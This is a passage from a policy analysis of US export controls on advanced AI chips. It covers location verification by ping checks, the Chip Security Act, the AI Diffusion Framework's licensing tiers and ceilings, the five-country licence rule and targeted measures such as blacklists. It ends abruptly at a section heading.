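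A chip's failure to reply is still useful information if someone knows which chips should reply. Suppose BIS expects a monthly reply from 100,000 chips. Smugglers have taken 500, which no longer reply, and another 2,000 stop replying because of faults, repairs or network changes. Only one in five of the chips that fail to reply has been smuggled. But these chips will not be spread evenly across sites. A site where 990 chips reply and ten do not probably has some broken machines, while a site where none of the 1,000 chips has ever replied is worth inspecting. Inspectors could therefore use repeated checks to choose which sites to visit, even if the checks cannot locate the missing chips.

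### What the known schemes would have looked like

If every GPU in the Super Micro case had been required to respond to a landmark server soon after delivery, those that smugglers allegedly repacked for China would have missed their first check. The dummy equipment that allegedly fooled inspectors could not have responded in their place, because it lacked the GPUs' cryptographic keys.

The smugglers could have adapted by installing the servers, passing the first check and then shipping them out. With monthly checks, the servers would have missed a check within about a month. That would have been too late to recover them, but an alarm in the scheme's first few months might have stopped most of the later orders.

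Ping checks might also have drawn attention to the Nvidia rack in Shanghai months before journalists found it. If the rack had stopped responding from Malaysia, Gigabyte or BIS could have asked the Malaysian buyer about it.

A tracking requirement would do little about chips already smuggled into China, because their owners have no reason to install new software that reports the chips' location.

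### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET published the most thorough comparison of the options in September 2026. Its researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen reviewed five kinds of method, which Tavenner lists in an interview with Feldgoise:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools, which are software for keeping track of machines
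- geolocation mechanisms, which include GPS, ping checks, and estimates based on the networks to which a chip connects

CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some were also hard to verify or not accurate enough.

GPS can locate a phone to within a few metres, but its signals may not get through the walls of a data centre. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, and IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake them for about $200. Location estimates based on nearby networks can be faked too, and one researcher did so for less than $120. These methods work well for an owner looking for a lost machine, but badly for a regulator, because the owner may be the one faking the location.

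CSET then compared the two methods that passed, physical inspections and ping checks. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, ping checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

Such a one-sided result suggests that the ranking does not depend on one convenient assumption. But the number of scenarios adds less support than it might seem to, because a computer can produce millions of them from one model, and they all omit whatever that model omits. The simulation also counts only detected chips, so it misses other benefits of physical inspections. An inspector who finds an empty room can question the staff, copy the records and build a case. CSET therefore recommends adding physical inspections to investigate leads from ping checks.

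CSET concludes that location verification would help BIS by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that it has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Feldgoise expected the extra costs to deter some smugglers but told Tavenner that nobody can know exactly how many.

The study recommends letting companies choose a method at first, so that industry can develop and test different approaches. BIS could later make the best ones compulsory. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise limits the companies' choice to methods that meet all four criteria. The study also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to operate the servers.

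The Megaspeed case supports the last two recommendations. Nvidia profited from the customer it was inspecting, and a ping system that relied on Nvidia's incomplete count of Megaspeed's chips would have missed the same 50,000 chips.

### What it would cost

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had been more optimistic in 2024, estimating that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

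Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This is hard to reconcile with the lower figure unless most of the landmark servers already exist. Some might, since a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used servers from Google's cloud.

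Either way, the servers are cheap compared with the trade. The higher figure is about a tenth of the BIS enforcement unit's 2026 budget, and roughly the price of a dozen servers with Nvidia's B300 chips on China's grey market. The larger expense may be the work of keeping the list of chips up to date, answering operators whose machines fail the check for innocent reasons, and sending inspectors to suspicious sites.

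Much of the necessary hardware seems to exist already. James Petrie, a computer security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the encryption key is built into its processors. If so, Nvidia would need to update the chips' firmware (the basic software that controls them) but not redesign the chips, which typically takes two or three years. IAPS thought the work could take as little as six months.

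### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

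Nvidia's announcement described an opt-in service that customers install themselves. An honest cloud company might use it to find faulty machines, and could show the results to a supplier that asked where its servers were. A smuggler would not install it, but most honest customers may not either, so Nvidia could infer very little from a missing installation.

If location checks were mandatory, refusing to take part would itself be suspicious. Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can build software to monitor large numbers of GPUs, but it does not replace ping checks that a customer cannot avoid without being noticed.

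### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a matching bill in the House. The original version would have required the most advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

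The requirement has since become more flexible, with a longer deadline. The first version allowed 180 days to put it into effect. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows a year. By then the Commerce Secretary would have to require a mechanism for any covered chip that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

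That duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date the act becomes law. If the department decided that ping checks were not ready on that date, it could probably settle for something weaker.

Under the bill, a mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the approved site, so ping checks are not specifically required. Newsroom America describes the options as inspections, company attestations and location signals. According to Rehman, one mechanism is enough, and the Commerce Department decides which.

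Much of the act's value therefore depends on that decision. Ping checks would give BIS evidence that does not rely on the buyer's honesty, and audits would suit data centres without an internet connection. An attestation could be little more than a signed promise, and smugglers already lie to suppliers about who will use the chips.

Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the criticism follows from the bill's wording. Commerce could fix this by ordering surprise visits, at least where the host government allowed them.

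Congress may pass the tracking requirement as part of its annual defence bill. The newest text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support five days earlier for a group of chip bills.

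The final duties may differ from those in the March version. Negotiators softened another chip measure, on manufacturing equipment, before adding it to the defence bill, and may have changed the tracking rules too. If the one-year deadline remains and the bill becomes law around the end of 2026, Commerce would have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

### Is the technology ready?

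In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it and other trade groups had asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia told him something different. He recalled in an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised by Newsroom America, that the company's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

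This is one side's account of a private conversation, and Foster wants the bill to pass. But it fits the H100 demonstration and Petrie's reading of Nvidia's documents, so "infeasible" looks like the weakest part of the association's complaint. "Untested" is much fairer, because nobody has publicly run ping checks on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were trying to cheat, and Foster's account doesn't cover other chip designers. The year allowed in the March version leaves time for trials, and CSET's plan to start with a choice of methods would help to find problems before any one method became compulsory.

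Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure, intensive verification and reliable international cooperation. That would be a strong argument against following every chip continuously. A monthly test of whether a chip is outside China needs far less, although investigating chips that fail would still require help from other governments.

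*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replies to the critics that an imperfect system can still make smuggling harder, more expensive and riskier. It compares tracking chips with tracking pizzas and Ubers, but the comparison is bad because a pizza company does not have to worry that its driver is faking the signal.

### The dispute over back doors

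Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely. In 2025 the Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently prompted in part by the bill, and Nvidia denied that its chips had either feature.

In a ping check, the landmark learns that a particular chip signed a number and how long the reply took, but it gets no access to the owner's data or programs. The owner also has to let the signal through. IAPS therefore describes the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims rather than a means of spying on them. CNAS (2025) likewise recommended software that would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China.

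*The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes wording that prevents anyone from reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The paper says the act explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches, but under this wording a company could apparently still add such a mechanism voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law.

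Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a stricter bill, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and could connect only after verification. Whoever issued the licences could presumably stop a chip from working by withholding one. IAPS also discussed remote shutdown and reduced performance as possible later uses of location data. Foreign buyers who see ping checks as a first step towards remote control of their chips therefore have some grounds for concern, even though the checks cannot turn a chip off.

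*The Export Control Cascade Part 2: Building an Attack Surface* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, raises a different security concern, that location checks could create an attack surface, or set of points where a hacker could try to get into a system. The concern is reasonable, because any program that accepts messages from outside can contain mistakes, and the same mistake would be present in every chip. But a program that only receives a number, signs it and sends it back can be very small. Outside experts could inspect it before Nvidia distributed it, which would also help customers who trust neither Nvidia nor the US government.

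R Street also complains that putting the act into the defence bill has hindered debate. A bill of more than 4,000 pages is a poor place to settle who may hold a list of the world's AI chips, how precise the location checks may be or how long anyone may keep the results.

### Would foreign buyers turn away?

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies, argues that a government mandate would make American products look like instruments of US control. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, it warns that this would drive away the countries that should be America's core customers. Huawei would obviously benefit, although Transformer considered Huawei's chips far behind American ones in quality and scale.

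CAIS Action Fund expects the opposite. It argues that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions that push customers towards Chinese suppliers and wider exports that smugglers can exploit. It says location checks would let BIS approve more sales safely. IAPS also thought the checks could reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries.

Neither side has much evidence, since no government has yet imposed such a requirement and watched how buyers responded. Their response probably depends on what they get in return. A Malaysian cloud company might accept a monthly ping if it could then buy chips without a licence. It would be less happy with the ping if it still needed the licence that BIS has required since November 2026. Buyers might also accept the checks more readily if an independent organisation ran the landmarks, as CSET recommends, instead of the US government.

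Chinese suspicion matters mainly for lawful sales to China. BIS can now license H200-class chips for Chinese buyers, and Beijing could discourage companies from buying anything that reports its location to a US-controlled server. Smugglers' customers in China can avoid this reporting by keeping the chips offline.

### A chip in the right place with the wrong user

A ping check, like an inspector's visit, does not show who is using a chip remotely. Tech Policy Press also makes this objection, noting that a GPU in Singapore could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

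Ping checks could even encourage renting through front companies by making smuggling the riskier option. BIS might still prefer renting to smuggling, since an operator can cut off a tenant. The new defence bill deals with remote users separately. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that it would oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips.

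## Blanket licensing: how it works and what it adds

Inspections and location checks work better if BIS has a list of who bought which chips and where the chips should be. The most thorough way to build that list is to require a licence for every sale, which the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 came close to doing.

### Five ways a rule can be broad

A blanket rule requires a licence to export a whole class of chips to most or all destinations, whoever the buyer is, though it may make exceptions for particular uses or small quantities. Exports can go ahead with a licence, so how much the rule restricts trade depends on whether BIS normally approves or refuses applications.

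| | AI Diffusion Framework | Five-country requirement, November 2026 | AI Overwatch Act, Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Worldwide | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and anywhere their companies operate |
| Chip | The top category of AI chips | Advanced AI chips | Both categories of data-centre chips, and others with fast memory or links |
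| Buyer | Everyone, with easier terms for companies from allied countries | Everyone except US-headquartered companies | Anyone located or headquartered in those countries |
| Use | Almost any | Almost any | Any |
| Quantity | Over about 1,700 H100s a year for most buyers | Any | Any |

Only the Framework is a full blanket rule. The five-country requirement covers far fewer places, but it would be stricter for a small Malaysian buyer, because a single server can need a licence. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill in Congress, is strict towards a narrow group of buyers and would relax the rules for some American companies.

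### How the Framework would have worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for every destination and then removed many low-risk sales through exceptions. It also controlled the weights (the learned numbers) of unpublished AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries:

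- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could buy chips for use there without a licence if they certified that they would follow the rules.
- **Tier 2** was everywhere else that was not in Tier 3, including Malaysia, Singapore, India and Poland.
- **Tier 3** was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, including China. BIS would presume that it should refuse their applications.

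A Tier 2 buyer had three ways to get chips. The simplest was an exception for small orders, which let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send the certification to BIS within 30 days of shipping.

For a larger order, the seller could apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips in the buyer's country reached a ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. It would then refuse further applications. BIS could double the ceiling if the country's government gave satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. Each application needed a purchase order or firm contract, so that sellers could not reserve part of the ceiling without a real customer.

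The third route was for a data-centre operator to become a "validated end user", which meant that BIS approved the operator in advance. There were two kinds:

- A **universal** operator had to be based in Tier 1. One approval let it build in most of the world, but it could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one country there. An American operator also had to keep at least half in the United States.
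- A **national** operator could be based in Tier 1 or Tier 2. It had a separate limit for each country, which rose over time and did not count towards that country's ceiling.

Dividing the limits by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives:

| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment under the small-order exception that the exporter must report | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
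| Tier 1 purchases that trigger a report to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 |
| Ordinary country ceiling, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 99,960 |
| National operator in one country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 269,900 |
| National operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

#### What approved operators had to do

Before approving an operator, officials would look for Chinese ownership, control or influence. Every February and August, an approved operator had to give BIS a count of its chips at each facility, including those it had lost, moved or resold. It also had to keep records for five years and let BIS audit its sites.

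The physical requirements included windowless computer halls and either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Shipments needed a documented chain of custody, and the operator had to report theft or tampering within 30 days. An outside assessor had to certify each year that the operator met the cybersecurity standards, which were based on those for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data.

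A universal operator also had to tell BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre and 60 days before moving chips between countries.

### A buyer of 1,000 chips and a buyer of 100,000

Suppose a Malaysian company had wanted 1,000 H100s. Their combined TPP is 15.8 million, so under the Framework the company could have bought them without a licence if it ordered directly from the exporter. BIS would have received a notice and a certificate. If the company had used a distributor, it would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have granted as long as Malaysia was below its ceiling.

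The result would have been different for 1,000 of Nvidia's faster B200s, which exceed the small-order limit by a third.

Since 19 November 2026, the Malaysian company has needed a licence for either order. An American company installing the same chips in Malaysia does not need one if the seller reports the transaction.

Now suppose the Malaysian company wants 100,000 H100s. Even if Malaysia's ordinary ceiling under the Framework had been doubled, it would have been about 200 chips too low, so the company would have had to become a national operator. It could then have installed all but about 40 of the chips by the end of 2025 and the rest in January 2026.

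An American cloud company with universal status would have needed more than 1.4 million H100-equivalents worldwide to put 100,000 H100s in Malaysia without exceeding 7% of its total. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would exceed the 7% limit, which helps explain why Oracle attacked the rule so persistently.

### Withdrawal and the gap that followed

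BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Framework and promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Morrison Foerster reports that both industry and foreign partners had protested before the decision.

The Framework's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. For example, BIS had required licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023, but the withdrawal made it unclear whether that requirement remained in force (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it did. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance addressed whether Chinese AI companies had been able to acquire advanced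 chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

A loosely worded withdrawal can therefore remove the new restrictions and also give sellers an argument for ignoring an old one, even if BIS considers that argument wrong.

### The five-country requirement

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed most of the Framework. It kept an exception for companies that develop, make or store the chips, which prevents the licence rules from stopping ordinary manufacturing.

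The same rule introduced the licence requirement for five countries where BIS found an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Unlike the Framework, the requirement has no published ceiling for each country from which buyers could see how many chips to expect.

The exemption for US-headquartered buyers is largely consistent with Glueck's argument that American cloud companies know where their chips are. It is looser than the Framework, which capped how much of their computing power American companies could place abroad. Oracle can now place unlimited computing power in Malaysia without this licence, provided the sellers report the sales and Oracle does not rent too much of the computing power to Chinese companies.

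But the exemption depends on where a company is headquartered, and an American headquarters does not make a company trustworthy. The company that admitted smuggling in the Operation Gatekeeper case was in Houston. A smuggler could set up an American parent for a Malaysian buyer, though the parent would have to be the buyer's real headquarters, and BIS could check the name in the seller's report. BIS could reduce this risk by limiting the exemption to companies that have passed a security review.

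The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over their Malaysian competitors. The US government may welcome this, but Malaysia's government is unlikely to believe that the rule is only meant to stop smuggling.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress has been considering a different kind of restriction. The AI Overwatch Act was partly a response to BIS's January 2026 loosening of its policy on chip sales to China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reports that the new policy also came with a way for the government to take a 25% fee from the exporters. An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. Lawfare reports that the Senate passed it but that negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

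Senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April. It divides chips into two groups:

- **Covered chips**, such as the H200, would need an individual licence. At least 30 days before granting one, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application, the buyer's name, the number of chips and an assurance that the buyer would not help the Chinese military.
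- **Restricted chips** could not receive a licence at all. This group includes any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as the B200.

For chips first sold after 1 January 2026, the restriction would start at a TPP of only 4,800. BIS could therefore license the H200 but would have to refuse a new chip of the same speed. The aim is presumably to let China buy only older products, although a chip's release date is a crude measure of what it can do.

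The bill would also cancel existing licences for chip sales to these countries and halt new ones until the administration had sent Congress a strategy for winning "the artificial intelligence race". The Senate's April text contains no special procedure for blocking a licence. Members who objected to a sale would have 30 days to pressure the administration or try to pass a law. Tom's Hardware, however, described the House version as giving Congress a veto.

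For sales outside the arms-embargoed countries, the bill would let a "trusted United States person" own and run AI chips without the usual licences. Such a company would have to check its customers, meet security standards, undergo annual audits or attestations, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Investors based in countries of concern could own no more than 10% of it. These conditions are much stricter than those in BIS's November exemption.

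### Does smuggling move to countries without licensing?

The best argument for a worldwide rule is that smugglers can move to countries a narrower rule doesn't cover. If BIS requires a licence for exports to Malaysia, a broker can register a company in a country that doesn't need one. The Framework cited reports that Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in several uncontrolled countries to buy chips.

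Later cases support this. The Indian company that reportedly supplied chips to Russia was outside the five countries, and so was the Japanese front company that allegedly ordered more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed. Nvidia's quick approval of Megaspeed shows that moving can also be quick.

But the Framework had a weak point in Japan too. Because Japan was in Tier 1, a genuinely Japanese company could have bought the servers without a licence by signing a certificate. If they contained 8,000 H100s, their total TPP would have been about 127 million, half the amount that triggered a report to BIS. A false certificate would have made prosecution easier but would not necessarily have stopped the shipment. To close this route, BIS would have had to require licences for sales to the closest US allies as well.

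Each added country also subjects more honest buyers to the licence requirement. BIS could instead add countries as evidence of smuggling appears, which would burden fewer honest buyers, but it would always be acting after the smuggling had started. Comparing server imports into the five countries with those into India and other likely alternatives may eventually show how much this matters, but three weeks after the rule took effect, it is too early to tell.

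### What licence records would add

If BIS had required licences earlier for servers going from Taiwan to Malaysia, the applications would have listed the buyer and the number of chips before the servers shipped. Inspectors could then have used the applications to choose which sites to visit and which serial numbers to request.

Megaspeed's imports show what this might have achieved. CSIS, using figures from SemiAnalysis, converted the Framework's country ceiling into about 13,200 GB300s. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of these chips into Malaysia in November 2025 alone. (The ceiling allows fewer GB300s than a comparison of 8-bit speeds would suggest, because TPP counts the chip's faster 4-bit performance.)

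If BIS had kept the Framework, Megaspeed could not have obtained an ordinary licence for 17,544 chips unless BIS raised Malaysia's ceiling. Otherwise, it would have had to become an approved operator while American officials were investigating it. Megaspeed could have ordered the chips through other companies, but hiding them among several licence applications would have been harder than importing them without having to apply.

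However, brokers who lie to manufacturers could also lie to BIS in licence applications. Licensing helps if officials compare the answers with customs records, ownership registers and earlier orders. An agency that cannot keep up with its existing leads may approve a plausible application without checking it.

BIS estimated that the Framework would generate 800 more submissions. At its standard figure of about half an hour per electronic filing, companies would spend roughly 400 hours on paperwork. That excludes the time officials spend reviewing applications and what companies lose while waiting for an answer. BIS also assumed that small orders would be exempt. Under the November rule, a Malaysian university that wants one server may need a licence, so officials would spend time reviewing a sale that poses much less risk than a cluster of 10,000 chips. Restoring some version of the small-order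 exception would be sensible.

### Do ceilings limit the damage?

Ceilings are meant to limit diversion when the other checks fail. A company in a Tier 2 country that deceived both the seller and BIS could divert no more chips than it had been allowed to buy. CSIS describes ceilings as a way to reduce the surplus that could eventually reach China, because officials cannot watch every installation.

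The ceilings limited how many chips China could get through any one country much better than how many it could get in total. If every chip under one country's ordinary ceiling had gone to China, it would have received 49,900 H100-equivalents, less than 8% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers took there by the end of 2025. But more than 100 Tier 2 countries each had their own ceiling, and approved operators' chips were allowed in addition.

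The ceilings also did not cover small orders. Thirty shell companies in one country, each buying 1,699 H100s, could have obtained about 51,000 a year without a licence. They would have had to find exporters willing to sell to them directly. BIS should also have been able to spot 30 new companies all buying just below the limit, though that would have depended on how carefully someone read the notices.

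The ceilings were also meant to keep most buyers from training the most advanced models, but they may have been too loose. At 40% utilisation, 49,900 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about two months, provided one company controls them all. The Framework treated models trained with more operations than that as the next, more dangerous generation.

The limits for approved national operators look stricter. BIS set them to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The limit for the end of 2026, about 269,900 H100-equivalents, is less than 40% of the H100s that Amazon's New Carlisle site could power. The largest sites have clearly grown well beyond the limit, though this doesn't show that the 12-month forecast was right.

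CSIS objected that the caps would become tighter as chips improved, since 50,000 H100s had the same TPP as only about 22,000 B200s. This is partly misleading, because the 22,000 B200s provide the same computing power. A stronger objection is that a fixed cap leaves a country further behind as other countries' clusters grow.

### The reaction of allies

The tiers caused offence partly because they seemed to rank countries by how friendly they were with the United States. Tier 2 put Israel, Switzerland and four NATO members (Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania) in the same group as Yemen. CSIS suggested that BIS may have judged some allies by how well they could enforce export controls, which is reasonable for chip sales but hard to explain to those allies.

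Defenders of the Framework could reply that few Tier 2 countries were likely to develop frontier AI anyway. CSIS answered that being unlikely to develop it is very different from being told you are "not allowed to try". It warned that some countries, even if they didn't turn to China, might gradually build their own technology to depend less on the United States.

Malaysia had the most to lose. CSIS cited SemiAnalysis forecasts that the country's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. Some of that growth worried American officials, since ByteDance alone was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027. A rule that did not affect Malaysia would have left open one of the main places where Chinese companies could rent American chips.

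The Framework was withdrawn before it was tested in practice, so nobody can measure how many partners it would have alienated, but the protests before its withdrawal show that it did political damage. The November rule offends fewer governments, but the five it singles out may each resent it more.

### The cost of the security standards

The requirements for approved operators would have made theft harder, but theft was not the problem in the known smuggling cases, and a guard would not stop an owner from shipping its own servers. The ownership review and half-yearly chip counts would have done more to prevent such smuggling than the windowless rooms.

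The requirements would also have burdened some companies more than others. Large American cloud companies already had many lawyers and much of the necessary security. CSIS expected newer operators in Tier 2 to find approval harder, partly because much of their networking equipment was Chinese and they would have to show that they were reducing their reliance on Chinese suppliers. Four American departments would have reviewed each application. A Malaysian company might reasonably have decided it was easier to let an American competitor build the data centre.

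The limits on universal operators would have affected fewer companies than Oracle's reaction suggested. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and Tier 1 countries had more than three-quarters. Many large providers could probably have met the 25% limit without moving anything. Oracle was unusual in relying so heavily on Malaysia.

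### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

Glueck warned that Chinese suppliers would fill any gap American companies left. Nvidia has a similar commercial interest in keeping foreign markets open. If Glueck is right, strict licensing could leave the United States with fewer customers and less information about where AI chips are.

In 2025 CSIS did not expect Huawei to replace Nvidia in the short term, because Huawei was at least one or two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing. The high price of smuggled Nvidia servers also suggests that Chinese chipmakers cannot yet meet demand at home. Beijing could still send some of Huawei's chips abroad for political reasons, but that would leave fewer for Chinese developers.

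The US government can also discourage foreign buyers from buying Chinese chips. On the day it announced the Framework's withdrawal, BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export controls, with penalties that include prison. A Malaysian cloud company that depends on American software and customers would have to take that warning seriously. The threat may work less well on a company that has already decided to buy everything from China.

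Glueck's prediction remains untested, because BIS withdrew the Framework before anyone had to comply. CSIS also warned that the rule might push countries towards open models, where China could come to lead. The best open models now come from China, but the rule cannot have caused this because it never applied. The five-country requirement should give a better test. If licences for Malaysia arrive quickly and its buyers still choose Huawei, Glueck's prediction will look stronger. If buyers switch only after waiting months for an answer from BIS, the delay will be more to blame than the licence requirement itself.

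## Targeted measures, and how the two approaches compare

A targeted measure focuses on the buyers, uses, quantities or routes that officials judge risky and leaves most trade alone. Glueck argued for this kind of control, which is attractive for an agency with few inspectors. BIS has several such tools, but each works only if officials choose the right target, and smugglers can respond by changing whatever officials are targeting, such as the buyer or the route.

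### Blacklists and warning signs

The simplest tool is the Entity List. A seller needs a licence to supply a listed company with goods under US control, and BIS usually refuses. Listing can seriously hurt an established manufacturer, which cannot easily change its name, factories and customers, but a shell company has much less to lose. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after officials visited it, whereas Nvidia had approved the company within four days of its creation. If a replacement can win approval that quickly, blacklisting will come too late to stop it from buying chips.

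BIS may even have approved a replacement for a company on its own blacklist, the Entity List. The Chinese server maker Inspur is on that list. Analysts think that Maginfra, which BIS cleared to handle Nvidia's H200 chips, may be an offshoot of Inspur, according to 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*.

Warning signs are meant to catch companies that are not yet on any list. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Framework, BIS published guidance on how sellers could recognise likely diversion. The signs included a customer that had not bought advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, an address that looked residential, and a data centre that could not show it had enough power, cooling and space for the servers.

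These questions are sensible, and the first would have flagged Megaspeed, which was founded in 2023. But the AI boom has also produced many honest companies since 2022, so a seller that refused every newcomer would lose a lot of legitimate business. Smugglers can also read the published signs and prepare their answers. For example, a broker can buy a dormant company with a longer history, or rent a few racks in a real data centre.

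The guidance did not ban sales to customers that show these signs, but a seller that ignores them may later be unable to deny that it knew of a high probability of diversion. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) warns exporters that a buyer's written assurance does not outweigh such evidence. That should worry a company like Nvidia, because US officials reportedly found its checks on customers inadequate, according to *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026).

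Nvidia now requires companies seeking to become official cloud partners, particularly in South-East Asia, to enrol in its monitoring system, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). Enrolment does not automatically require them to share location data with Nvidia or the US government. The requirement is still an improvement on an entirely voluntary system, but it does not cover anyone who buys a server through a distributor without seeking partner status.

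### Approving a data centre or making a deal with its government

BIS can also approve a particular data centre in advance, so that sellers don't need a licence for each shipment. It first offered this to foreign AI data centres in autumn 2024, and the Framework later used the same idea for its two kinds of approved operator. Officials can study one site's owners, security and customers far more carefully than thousands of separate orders.

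The weakness is that an approval can stay in force after the facts behind it have changed. Tenants change, owners sell, and chips can leave an approved building as easily as any other. Under an older version of the scheme, for companies in China, BIS gave trusted status to SMIC, now China's largest chipmaker, in 2007, then put it on the Entity List in 2020. The company may have changed more in those thirteen years than BIS's judgement of it did, but that is a reason for approvals to expire unless renewed.

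The US government has attached conditions to agreements with whole countries in the Gulf. The White House said in May 2025 that the United Arab Emirates had promised strong protections against diversion as part of an AI agreement. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

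Each allowance comes to about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The Framework's ordinary ceiling would have allowed a whole country only about 13,200 GB300s over three years, by CSIS's conversion. Glueck's case is strongest here, because this many chips need large, conspicuous buildings and the two companies have good reason to protect their future supply.

The risk is mostly political. A government that has promised investment in American data centres expects its chips, and Washington would find it awkward to halt deliveries over a missed report or a questionable tenant. The broader the deal, the more the United States would have to lose by enforcing any one condition. Outsiders also cannot judge how strict the conditions are without seeing the detailed terms.

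### The terms for selling H200s to China

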